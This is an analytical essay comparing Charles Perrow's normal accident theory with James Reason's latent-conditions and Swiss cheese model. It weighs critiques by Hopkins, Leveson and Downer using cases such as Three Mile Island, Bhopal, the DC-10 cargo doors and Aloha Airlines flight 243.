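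These figures are good evidence that most causes were present before the operator did anything wrong, but weaker evidence that the trouble usually starts with top management. The categories most directly tied to managers, which are planning and scheduling, supervision, and policy, together make up 15 per cent of the human performance problems. That is about 8 per cent of all root causes, no more than Reason's figure for operators. Design faults, at 33 per cent, and deficient procedures or documentation, at about 22 per cent, contribute far more, but they support the claim about top management only if one assumes that managers were behind them. The analysis also did not cover plants that had no significant events, which may have had many of the same faults.

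### Types and tokens

Reason thought organizations spent too much effort on preventing exact repeats of the last accident. He explained this mistake with a distinction that Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden, had first applied to accidents. A type is a general failing, and a token is a particular instance of it. Deficient training, for example, is a type, and its tokens might include a crew that does not recognize a hazard and another that cannot keep up with its work. Each of these tokens can in turn act as a type and produce many different unsafe acts.

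On this view, fixing types is more effective than preventing individual unsafe acts, because one type can produce an almost unlimited number of them. Most of these acts are impossible to foresee, and some are bizarre. A new rule may prevent one of them but leaves the rest as likely as before. In 2000 Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming until somebody drains the swamp.

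The DC-10 airliner shows what can happen when a manufacturer fixes only a token. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables that ran through it, but the pilot managed to land. Government investigators recommended changes to the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10, near Paris. The floor collapsed again, and all 346 people on board died. The American regulator ordered changes to every DC-10 only after this second accident. It later required all wide-bodied jets to be able to survive a large hole in the fuselage, whatever caused it.

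Managers seldom get the information they need to fix types. Most organizations record accidents and injuries, which is too late to prevent them. Some also audit unsafe acts, but the results rarely reach anyone above the supervisors. Reason wanted senior managers to receive regular information about the state of training, scheduling, maintenance and working conditions, but found that few organizations collected it. He still thought safeguards were necessary, because some unsafe acts will occur whatever managers do.

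### The Swiss cheese picture

In the early 1990s, Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air accident investigation bureau, suggested comparing safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Reason made the comparison famous in his 2000 article for non-specialists. Each hole is a weakness that an active failure or a latent condition has made in a safeguard. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and a hazard causes harm only when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

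Reason knew that gaps in different safeguards might share a cause. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), he argued that an organization's culture affects everything it does, so culture can open gaps in all the organization's safeguards and keep those gaps aligned.

The picture is easy to remember but easy to misread. In 2005 Thomas Perneger tested health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Larouzee and Le Coze report that only 30 per cent of them recognized that a hole could be an active error, and that about half misunderstood the arrow that passes through the holes.

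### Is the picture a row of dominoes?

Leveson was harsher, writing in 2011 that Reason had merely reinvented the domino model, published in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. Heinrich drew five dominoes: a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. When the first falls, it knocks over the rest. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) added that each failure in Reason's picture is "necessary and sufficient" for the next. She also objected that the picture gave too much weight to operator errors and seemed to leave out design errors.

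Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replied that she had confused two kinds of cause. A cause is necessary if the effect would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring about the effect, provided nothing else changes. A falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next one. One safeguard's failure is not sufficient to make the next one fail, and Reason expected the next one to hold. But each failure is necessary, because any one safeguard could have prevented the accident by working.

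Hopkins is right about what Reason wrote. The 1990 paper describes the causes of an accident as "each one necessary but singly insufficient", and it lists designers among the people who create latent conditions. Leveson's own account of Bhopal is very close to Reason's. She describes years of cost-cutting and neglected safeguards, and calls the worker who washed the pipes a minor figure because some other error would eventually have set off an accident.

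Her objection is stronger against the picture than against Reason's text. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that safeguards are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the collapse of the rest. A row of dominoes describes such a case better than separate slices do. Hopkins says this is not a fault in the model, and Reason's remarks on culture support him. But people who know only the picture could easily assume that the holes in one slice are unrelated to the holes in the next.

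Leveson also considers accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines on a signal from the landing legs, and apparently did so while the craft was still above the surface. Reason could call the flawed specification a latent condition, because it existed long before the landing. But that label would not have helped an engineer find the flaw, since no part was broken and no safeguard had an obvious hole.

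Hopkins's defence also creates a problem for Reason. Hopkins argues that people can prevent accidents by learning which changes would have prevented past ones, without having to predict the future. This is a sound defence of the picture as a tool for investigators. But Reason wanted to find latent conditions before an accident, and had said that his comparison would fail if people could find them only in hindsight. A manager may know which weaknesses were necessary for the last accident and still not know which of the hundreds present today will contribute to the next.

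### How far back should investigators look?

If a cause is anything without which the accident would not have happened, every accident has endless causes. Hopkins gives the example of an injured worker who would have been unharmed if he had stayed home that day. He recommends that investigators concentrate on causes that somebody can control.

Reason had worried about this himself. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he warned that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. But three pages later, as Young and colleagues point out, he still described removing latent conditions in advance as the best way to make a system safer.

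He gave more detail at two conferences in 2003, where he said that remote factors have little specific connection with any one accident, affect many systems at once, and are mostly outside managers' control. A more exhaustive inquiry will find more of them. They are also present when nothing goes wrong, so only causes closer to the event can distinguish an accident from normal operation. This last point limits his first assumption, that more latent conditions make an accident more likely. The assumption may hold for faulty alarms and missing instructions, which only some plants have. It is much less useful for conditions like commercial pressure, which nearly every company faces.

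Young and colleagues argue that Australian investigators went too far in applying Reason's model to the case of a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a flooded runway in Bangkok in September 1999. None of the 410 people on board reported a serious injury. Just before touchdown, the captain told the first officer to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later, the captain pulled back the thrust levers to land after all, without saying so or taking over the controls. The investigators identified deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues reply that the captain's action started the event, and that if it was irrational, none of the latent conditions is relevant.

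That conclusion does not follow. The captain's action may have been necessary for the accident, but so may the poor training, if a better prepared crew could have stopped the aircraft in time. Young and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that the investigators should have tried harder to find out why he changed his mind. They suspect stress, fatigue and perhaps panic. If he was tired, the way the crew's hours were planned may still be part of the cause, but if he panicked, there may be no weakness in the airline that explains it.

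## Where do Perrow and Reason agree, and where do they disagree?

Reason built part of Perrow's theory into his own. In 1990 he cited *Normal Accidents* when he wrote that the more complex, interactive, tightly coupled and opaque a system is, the more latent conditions it will hold. A system is opaque when the people who run it cannot see or understand what it is doing. Perrow had treated opacity mainly as a part of interactive complexity. Reason emphasized that defence in depth also causes opacity, because elaborate safeguards stand between operators and the process they control.

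In Perrow's theory, complexity and coupling explain accidents directly, because they let small failures interact and spread. In Reason's, they contribute indirectly, by increasing the number of latent conditions. Reason did not spell out how, but presumably a complicated system requires more decisions about design, maintenance and procedures, and each decision can introduce a weakness that opacity helps to hide. If that is all complexity does, an organization can make up for a dangerous structure by searching harder for weaknesses. Perrow thought searching would help only up to a point.

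Larouzee and Le Coze use Reason's later picture to describe the borrowing, saying he turned Perrow's thesis into a problem of holes lining up in successive safeguards. They also think he may have turned Turner's incubation period into the idea of resident pathogens, since he knew Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who worked with Turner. The influence seems to have run mostly from Perrow to Reason. Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia entry cites more than a dozen other researchers but not Reason.

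Reason's picture of accidents as holes lining up across safeguards shows failures coinciding, but it leaves out Perrow's point that failures act on one another. At Three Mile Island, the leak made the core boil, and the boiling raised the water level that the operators were using to check for a leak. An engineer who knows how often each safeguard fails, and whether the failures share a cause, can estimate how often they will all fail together, but can't tell from that estimate that one failure will make another look like its opposite.

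### The main differences

| | Perrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What explains accidents | Interactive complexity and tight coupling | Latent conditions that combine with active failures and local triggers |
| What people can foresee | Many single failures, but not all their interactions | Latent conditions, but not all the triggers |
| What is inevitable | An occasional system accident in some systems | Some latent conditions in every organization |
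| Main remedy | Simplify the system and loosen its coupling, or scale back or abandon it if it could cause a catastrophe | Find and correct latent conditions, and maintain safeguards |
| Who must act | Designers, and governments that decide which systems to allow | Senior managers, with help from safety specialists |

The two theories are closer than short summaries suggest. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that people can always try harder to be safe, and should. He called component failure accidents "vastly more frequent" than system accidents and said that people could prevent them. He considered commercial air travel safer than being at home, even though he put aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems. By contrast, the patient safety website of an American health agency sums up Perrow as holding that a major accident becomes almost inevitable in some settings "regardless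 of steps taken to increase safety".

Reason granted that no organization can remove every latent condition or foresee every local trigger, such as the unusually cold night before the Challenger launch. He aimed to make a system as robust "as is practicable". Yet he can sound as absolute as Perrow in the other direction. In 2000 he wrote that latent conditions "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs", which a reader could take as a promise to prevent all accidents.

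Perrow and Reason also agree about commercial pressure. In Perrow's purest case of a system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong and there was no pressure to produce. But he added that such pressure increases the number of small failures, and so the opportunities for them to interact. Reason similarly assumed that an accident becomes more likely as latent conditions accumulate, and he came to accept that a latent condition need not come from a mistake. In both theories, an accident can happen without anyone being at fault, and an organization can reduce its risk by having fewer things wrong at once.

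### Different accidents

Part of their remaining disagreement comes from their choice of cases. Reason drew his distinction between active failures and latent conditions from Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl, the Herald of Free Enterprise and King's Cross. Perrow did not count Bhopal, Challenger or Chernobyl as system accidents.

The Chernobyl accident fits Reason's theory but not Perrow's. The plan for testing a voltage generator required the crew to switch off the emergency cooling system. When the reactor's power became unstable, the operators improvised and disabled its remaining safeguards. Reason classed their violations as active failures. He also saw longer-standing weaknesses behind them, including the Soviet Union's lack of a culture of reporting mishaps so that operators elsewhere might learn from them. Perrow considered mistakes on this scale a reason not to class the accident as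 a normal accident.

Many readers missed the exclusion. *Technology Review*, reviewing the new edition of Perrow's book in March 2000, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had borne out his warnings perfectly, even though he discussed these disasters himself in that edition's afterword.

The exclusion leaves Perrow's theory with few disasters to explain. By his own account, the system accidents he identified at nuclear plants other than Three Mile Island were close calls. Those at chemical plants, on aircraft and at sea caused deaths and damage but no catastrophe. His theory is therefore mostly a warning about catastrophes that could happen, and Reason's has the better claim to explain the worst accidents of the 1980s. The record of disasters gives Perrow little support, but it does not refute him, because he expected system accidents to be rare and catastrophes rarer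 still.

Perrow's boundary between normal accidents and other accidents is also less clear than he suggested, because an accident can involve both avoidable mistakes and an interaction that nobody anticipated. He did not classify the loss of Challenger as a normal accident. But the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), an American report on medical error, explains the loss by a combination of brittle seals, unexpected cold, a design that relied on those seals, and changes in the roles of NASA and its contractor. The report presents this as an example of faults interacting in an unanticipated way, which is how Perrow defined a normal accident.

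SINTEF distinguishes what Reason called organizational accidents by how many people contributed and how widely those people were spread across the organization. It distinguishes Perrow's normal accidents by how many failures occurred and how surprising the accident was. The two kinds overlap, since an accident with many failures is likely to involve many departments.

The train collision at Åsta in Norway was an organizational accident in Reason's sense but not a normal accident in Perrow's. A northbound train left a station on a single-track line when it should have waited, and ran into another train. The line had no automatic system to stop a train that passed a red signal. The control centre had no reliable way to reach every train by radio, and no audible collision alarm, which would have given the controllers three or four more minutes to warn the drivers. Several parts of the railway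 had contributed to these gaps, so the accident was organizational. Preventing it didn't require anyone to imagine a strange interaction, because it resembled a collision at Tretten in 1975 and several people had warned that such a thing could happen again.

### Could anyone have recognized the combination?

Perrow accepted that the individual failures in a system accident can be familiar. Three of the four failures he counted at Three Mile Island had happened before. Reason wrote that the factors behind an accident often combine in ways nobody could foresee. The remaining dispute is whether people can recognize a dangerous combination before it occurs, or at least enough of the contributing factors to prevent it.

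Reason relied mainly on the second possibility. Inspectors who replace a leaking valve prevent every accident that would have required the leak, including accidents nobody has imagined. This is a strong answer to Perrow as long as the conditions that combine to cause an accident look like faults beforehand.

Perrow's best examples involve conditions that did not look like faults before the accident. The gas tanks that misled the firefighters on the Dauntless Colocotronis stood just inside a door, which Perrow called a sensible place to keep them until they were exchanged for full ones. He argued that a rule requiring them to be stored elsewhere would hardly have made the ship safer, because nobody knew where the next fire would be. Reason could reply that a ship can keep gas tanks away from all its enclosed passageways, so nobody needs to predict the fire. But that rule is easier to think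 of after hearing about this fire, and a ship contains many other objects that might mislead a fire crew.

Another of his examples, which *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* reproduces, comes from an engineer at a chemical plant. The plant's start-up procedure was based on the assumption that lowering the fuel pressure in a furnace would always change the temperature of the gas coming out. The staff later learned that this was false when there was more fuel than the air could burn, because the excess passed on unburned and left the temperature unchanged. An operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge how far to lower the pressure. The engineer wrote that the failure would not have occurred if the staff had known this earlier. He also feared that the lesson would be forgotten as the staff changed.

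Reason would call the procedure a latent condition. But an auditor who checked it against the best knowledge at the plant would have approved it, because the staff gained the missing knowledge only through the accident. Downer later challenged the broader idea that failures are always foreseeable in principle.

Two Union Carbide plants provide conflicting evidence on whether inspections can find a plant's weaknesses before an accident. After Bhopal, the company had a similar but much smaller accident in West Virginia, and hospitals treated about 100 people. According to Perrow, government inspectors had visited the West Virginia plant shortly beforehand and declared it very safe. They returned after the accident, called the plant "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. At Bhopal, the company's auditors had found many of the important weaknesses two years before the accident.

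The West Virginia case supports Perrow's suspicion that knowing the outcome changes what inspectors see. It does not show that the weaknesses were invisible, since a better inspection might have found them. Bhopal supports Reason, although an auditor can list defects without predicting how they will combine. Perrow also complains that investigators ignore similar systems that run safely. After an accident, they might find two conditions that also exist at safe plants and miss a third that made the difference. Reason's method could still prevent a repeat by removing either known condition, provided the accident required it, but the third would remain and might later combine with something else.

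The same disagreement affects what each man expected of good organizations. Reason admired high-reliability organizations, which are said to run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. In 1990 he described research by Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley on American air traffic control, an electricity company and two aircraft carriers. These organizations all relaxed their usual hierarchy when work became intense. If a controller had too many aircraft on the screen, for instance, colleagues gathered silently and pointed out the dangers. In an emergency, people took up roles they had rehearsed. But Reason wrote that the emergency arrangements took effect on "unequivocal signs that a well-defined danger is imminent", and the operators at Three Mile Island had no such sign.

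### Both theories in a report on medical error

The Institute of Medicine said its account of why accidents happen relied heavily on both Perrow and Reason. It applied their ideas to an operation in which a patient prone to high blood pressure received an overdose but recovered. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier had set up three infusion devices, which pump drugs into a vein. One was a slightly different model from those she knew. The anaesthetist arrived late from another operation and only glanced at the devices. During surgery, a drug flowed freely from one device while he was dealing with a blocked tube on another.

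The report used Perrow's terms to explain why the arrangement was prone to accidents. Three devices were running close together, two had problems at once, and each step depended on the one before. It then used Reason's terms to list what the hospital could correct, including the variety of models, the crowded schedule, the training of new staff and the lack of a standard check between nurse and anaesthetist. Retraining the nurse alone would have left most of these weaknesses uncorrected.

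The hospital never found out exactly what had happened. Somebody had thrown away the tubing, engineers found the pump in working order, and the nurse and the anaesthetist blamed different mistakes. Even so, the hospital could have bought fewer pump models and introduced a standard check, which would have made several possible versions of the accident less likely. Reason's approach is best suited to this kind of case, because the weaknesses were recognizable even though the hospital never learned how they had combined.

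The report followed Perrow in calling health care prone to accidents and Reason in concluding that hospitals could do much to prevent them. It recommended simpler and more standardized processes, as Perrow might have, but also more redundancy and backup systems, which he distrusted because they add complexity. It did not take up his proposal to abandon the most dangerous systems. He meant that proposal for technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once, whereas the report noted that medical accidents usually harm one patient at a time, and patients who need surgery cannot do without it.

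## Are some accidents really unavoidable?

When Perrow called accidents in some systems inevitable, he could have meant three things: that a serious accident will happen if people run the system for long enough, that nobody could foresee the particular accident that happens, or that no amount of effort can push the risk below a certain level. The third claim is the strongest, and Perrow needs something like it to justify abandoning a technology, but much of his argument supports only the first two.

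An accident will happen sooner or later in any activity whose risk stays above zero, including many that nobody wants to ban. Suppose an industry has 400 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. Over 25 years, or 10,000 plant-years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. If engineers reduce the yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, the chance over the same period is only about 10 per cent, and the plants would have to run for about 173 years before an accident became more likely than not. An accident is eventually inevitable at either level of risk, but a government might reasonably ban the industry at the higher level and allow it at the lower one.

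Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, point out that no accident-free record could disprove such a claim, because the accident might still happen tomorrow. They would still teach it to engineers because they think society does not accept it, even if it is a truism. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives the example of nuclear reactors, which he thinks would probably be politically unacceptable unless officials left the possibility of a catastrophe out of their decisions entirely. Even the weakest claim is worth making when somebody promises that an accident will never happen.

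Perrow usually claimed more than this. In 1981 he forecast about sixteen serious accidents or near accidents over what he estimated to be the next 400 plant-years, or about one every 25 plant-years. That is a claim about the size of the risk, and experience could prove it wrong. Perrow (2011) later wrote that some complex systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort".

### Perrow's argument step by step

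Perrow's argument for the stronger claims has five premises:

1. Nothing is perfect, so small faults are always present.
2. In a complex system, these faults can combine in more ways than anyone can examine.
3. Nothing distinguishes the faults that will combine disastrously from the many that won't.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the damage spreads before operators understand what is happening.
5. Better training, equipment and safeguards cannot eliminate every dangerous combination, and new safeguards make the system more complex.

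He concluded that some accidents can be neither foreseen nor prevented.

Few engineers would dispute that small faults are always present. Perrow cited ammonia plants. The industry was mature, but its plants still shut down ten or eleven times a year on average and had a fire about every eleven months. Downer adds that engineers could have designed a near-perfect valve for Three Mile Island for, say, ten million dollars, but could not have done the same for every component.

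In Downer's version of the second premise, the odds against any particular combination of trivial faults may be a billion to one, but a system with millions of parts offers billions of opportunities for such combinations. If a plant had a billion independent dangerous combinations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one occurring that year would be about 63 per cent. With a million such combinations, it would be 0.1 per cent. Nobody has counted the dangerous combinations in a real plant, so Downer shows how very unlikely events can add up to a likely one, but not that they do so in any particular system.

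Downer puts most weight on the third premise. He argues that before an accident, a stuck valve or a hidden warning light looks like any of the countless small irregularities in a system that is working normally. Turner and Reason assumed that people could, at least in principle, recognize the signs of a coming disaster. If Downer is right, system accidents have no such signs.

Once an accident has begun, operators tend to explain strange readings by something familiar. A supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the staff knew they were experiencing something different, but had based each decision on something they knew about. Their training covered only accidents the plant's designers had anticipated, and Perrow thought it could hardly cover more, because so many combinations of faults are possible.

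These premises make a reasonable case that people cannot foresee every accident. They make a much weaker case that the risk has a floor because, as Reason argued, people can reduce a risk without knowing what form the accident would take. If an accident requires three independent faults, and the staff halve the frequency of every kind of fault in the plant, the accident becomes one eighth as likely, whichever three faults it requires. Perrow needs the fifth premise to establish a floor, and his reasons for it are practical. He wrote that anything dangerous would be far too expensive if all its equipment had to be the best available, but that depends on how much owners and governments are willing to pay. The complexity that safeguards add also depends on their design. Downer accepted in 2019 that people can greatly reduce the number of accidents and denied only that they can eliminate them,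 so he does not defend a floor either.

### Hopkins's objections

Andrew Hopkins, who later defended Reason against Leveson, has been Perrow's most persistent critic. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he objected that the theory applies to very few accidents, has poorly defined concepts, seems wrong in some crucial respects, and is of little use to policymakers.

Perrow admitted that few accidents qualify. Downer sees no fault in this, since a theory can be correct about a small class of accidents and leave the rest to other theories. He also thinks it useful for policymakers to know that some accidents are unpreventable, even if the theory doesn't help them prevent any. But a government deciding whether to close an industry needs to know how large the risk is, and a theory about a rare kind of accident doesn't provide that figure.

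The objection that the concepts are vague is harder to answer, because even sympathetic readers apply them differently. Perrow considered assembly lines loosely coupled, but Downer calls them tightly coupled because one fault stops the whole line. Perrow treated the failures of the DC-10's cargo door as system accidents, but Downer says they were component failure accidents because the latch was a single point of failure. Silvast and Kelman add that the verdict on any accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the system at Three Mile Island was one power station, the similar accident at Davis-Besse happened outside it. If the system also included the manufacturer and the regulator, some people within it already knew about the danger.

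In 2011 Perrow gave Fukushima as an example of the disasters that normal accidents produce, but he excluded it a year later, after the plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings. The new evidence was about the plant's managers and didn't change how complex or tightly coupled the plant was. Downer replies that a normal accident is an ideal type, which can help people think about accidents even if real cases are hard to classify. That is a fair defence of the concept, but Perrow also wanted to use it to decide which technologies to abandon, which requires people to apply it consistently.

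Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argued that it was not, even by Perrow's definition, and that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. He thought Perrow had wanted to move the blame away from front-line operators, and noted that a management explanation does this equally well. In a later paper, *Issues in safety science*, he wrote that the theory "fails to explain any real accident". This seems too sweeping, because the explosions on the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis fit Perrow's definition well. But if Hopkins is right about Three Mile Island, Perrow loses the case he relied on most.

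### Did the warnings stand out only afterwards?

Perrow himself recorded much of the evidence that people had ignored warnings before Three Mile Island. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, had written a long memo about reactors of the same make. He explained that a leak could make readings in the pressurizer rise while pressure in the core fell, and that operators might then cut back the emergency injection and damage the core. The NRC received the memo in November 1977, and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, received it in April 1978. Nine months later, and two months before the accident, Babcock & Wilcox replied that it had already considered these matters.

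Babcock & Wilcox's own staff had also warned the company. An engineer named Kelley investigated the accident at Davis-Besse and proposed telling every plant with this equipment not to cut the injection too early. His superior, Dunn, circulated the proposal, but only one engineer responded, and he had misunderstood it. The proposal then went to the customer service department, where it stayed for months. A colleague met Karrasch, the responsible manager, at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said, in effect, that there was no problem, and hurried off to a meeting. The colleague was unsure which problem he meant and did not pursue it. The company sent the warning to its customers only after Three Mile Island.

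The plant had warnings as well. Its relief valve had already stuck once, and valves of this kind had failed at least eleven times elsewhere. The plant's own procedures required operators to close the backup valve whenever the pipe below the relief valve was hotter than 130°F, but they had left it open for weeks while the pipe was well above that temperature.

Perrow replied that these warnings stand out only because we know what happened next. Karrasch denied that communication had failed. He said the matter had a low priority because his office was busy with other work, apparently including new safety standards from the regulator. Perrow agreed that everyone at the company had done what they were supposed to do, and that the priority was wrong "only in retrospect". Most things that go wrong in a plant do no harm, and alarms always outnumber accidents. If every plant, laboratory and manufacturer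 passed on every warning, the staff couldn't pick out the important ones. An operator who had read Kelley's advice would still have had to remember it, perhaps years later, and recognize that it applied to this accident. Perrow concluded that the warnings of a normal accident are "socially constructed", because investigators keep looking after the accident until they find something that can pass for a warning.

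This is a good reply about the hot pipe, at least as the operators saw it, since they had watched a hot pipe do no harm for weeks. It is much weaker for the two memos. Michelson and Kelley did not need hindsight, because they identified the dangerous response before the accident and explained why it was dangerous. Kelley's colleagues also spent months trying to get an answer, which people do not do for every routine report. Perrow could still argue that the manufacturer received many equally alarming memos about dangers that never materialized. If it received thousands a year, it probably could not have acted on them all, but it could have investigated twenty. Perrow gives no figure for these memos, only for the 2,000 routine reports the regulator received.

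His better defence is that the experts disagreed. Some at Babcock & Wilcox shared the operators' fear of filling the pressurizer completely, so the right instruction was not obvious even to people who had read the memo. But they did not need to settle that question to warn operators that the pressurizer might mislead them. The central part of the accident was foreseeable, because people had foreseen it. This supports Hopkins's reading of Three Mile Island, but it does not show that every accident is preceded by warnings like Michelson's or Kelley's.

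### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Downer thinks more accidents are unavoidable than Perrow recognized. Perrow believed that sufficiently careful people could prevent component failure accidents. Downer replies that even an accident with a single cause can be unforeseeable, if engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. He calls this an epistemic accident ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge").

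His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988 with 95 people on board. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot length of the cabin roof tore away. The rush of air swept out a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, the only person to die. The pilots landed on Maui with first-class passengers strapped to their seats in the open air.

Boeing's engineers had planned for a tear in the fuselage. They had divided the aluminium skin into panels ten inches square and surrounded each with "tear straps", strips meant to divert a spreading crack so that a flap of skin would open and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. To test it, the engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, to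 represent twice the aircraft's planned life, and found no major cracks. The aircraft used for flight 243 had made 89,680 flights.

But it was also 19 years old, it had always flown in warm, salty air, and the glue between its overlapping sheets of skin had bonded badly. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal. FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the American aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains that the glue was supposed to carry the load across each joint. Where it failed, the rivets carried the load, and tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew that such cracks could occur, but believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On flight 243, a row of small cracks suddenly joined into one that was too long for the tear straps to stop.

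Downer argues that no testing programme can rule out this kind of mistake. An endless number of conditions might affect a test's result, and engineers can reproduce only some of them. They have to decide which ones matter, partly on the basis of the theory they are testing. Boeing's engineers believed that fatigue depended mainly on how often a fuselage was pressurized, so they repeatedly pressurized a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry laboratory.

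Another of his examples suggests that people can sometimes find a false assumption before it causes an accident. In the late 1990s, a German company modified a common bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Elaine Ingham, a researcher in Oregon, the American environmental regulator had tested the bacterium only in sterile soil. Her team added it to soil containing other living organisms, and the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Scientists dispute how close anyone came to releasing the bacterium, and Ingham withdrew her claim that the regulator had formally approved field trials. Even so, a different test exposed the false assumption before any disaster occurred.

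### Was the Aloha accident unforeseeable?

The 737's record gives reasons to doubt Downer's reading. Airlines had reported corrosion in the joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the glued design in 1972. In 1987, after cracks had appeared on aircraft in service, Boeing recommended inspecting many of the joints. The FAA required inspections of only two of them, and the joint that failed on flight 243 was not one of the two.

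The airline's maintenance also had problems. It scheduled major inspections by hours flown, although fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, and its planes made short trips, so they accumulated flights about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. It also split each major inspection into 52 parts and fitted some of them into overnight checks. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding the flight but didn't tell the crew.

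The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, named the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause. The vote was 4–1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. The board believed the airline had "sufficient information regarding lap joint problems" to find and repair the damage, according to *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*, a summary of the board's report.

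Downer answers that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that few sanctions, if any, followed. He says experts could look straight at the cracks without knowing what they meant. The FAA partly agrees. It writes that many people in the industry knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand the implications. It also shows that experts left this part of the skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft because they wrongly expected any serious tear to open a safe and obvious flap. The same mistake therefore undermined both the tear straps and the inspections, which made it a common-cause failure.

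The way the cracks joined may well have been unforeseeable, but the accident was probably avoidable. A mechanic who repaired every corroded joint would have prevented it without knowing that small cracks could suddenly link up. Downer says his argument does not depend on this case. He reasons that if some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain, then epistemic accidents must exist. This does not strictly follow, because the false beliefs that cause accidents might all result from carelessness. But it would be surprising if careful engineers were never wrong about anything dangerous.

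A belief can also stop being well founded while a system is in use. Downer suggests that Fukushima was partly an epistemic accident, because its flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when engineers designed the plant. He concedes that this argument is weaker if the science had changed by 2011. When an owner keeps relying on an outdated estimate, a reasonable mistake becomes a latent condition.

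### What people can learn from each kind of accident

Downer's comparison of epistemic accidents with Perrow's system accidents comes down to four differences:

| | System accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ordinary failures that interact unexpectedly | A well-founded belief that is false |
| Where it is more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
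| Will it happen again? | The same combination is unlikely to recur | Likely, until engineers correct the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little about how the parts work | That a theory or a test was wrong |

The Comet, an early British jet airliner, shows how an epistemic accident can recur. One broke up over the Mediterranean on 10 January 1954. Investigators could not at first work out why, and another broke up on 8 April. They eventually found that cracks had started at the corners of the square windows, where stress had concentrated, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Engineers also changed how they managed fatigue after flight 243, and Downer reports that no similar accident has followed.

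Three Mile Island fits Perrow's description of a system accident poorly. The most important part of the accident had already occurred at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, although Perrow writes that the exact combination of failures might not recur in ten thousand years. The accident also taught engineers something useful. Babcock & Wilcox afterwards arranged for its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, which made them less dependent on the relief valve. A combination of failures is unlikely to recur only if every detail has to match, and engineers can often prevent many combinations by changing a part they share.

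If Downer is right about epistemic accidents, their risk should fall as engineers gain experience with a design and rise when they depart from it. He finds this pattern in civil aviation, where manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because they would lose the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium behaves. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft takes fifty to seventy years. Much of that understanding came from crashes. Downer (2024) concludes in *Rational Accidents* that other industries cannot copy the practices that make jetliners safe as easily as people believe, so we should doubt similar claims of extreme reliability elsewhere. Aircraft engineers could learn from hundreds of accidents, most of which harmed only the people on board. The builders of a nuclear plant have far fewer identical machines to learn from,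 and the public may not accept even one accident.

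## What evidence bears on the two theories?

A single accident rarely settles the dispute between Perrow and Reason, because each theory can explain most accidents after the event. But both men also made claims about large numbers of systems, which researchers can compare with accident records. Perrow's theory implies that complex and tightly coupled systems should have more system accidents than others, while Reason's implies that organizations with many latent conditions should have more accidents than similar organizations with few.

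### Accident rates across industries

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow's chart is a poor guide to which industries are dangerous. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He considered mining more linear and loosely coupled, but it has a bad safety record. They also object that he placed manufacturing low on the chart, although it includes dangerous facilities such as oil refineries and chemical plants. The chemical plant example fails because Perrow listed those plants separately, in the same cell as nuclear plants.

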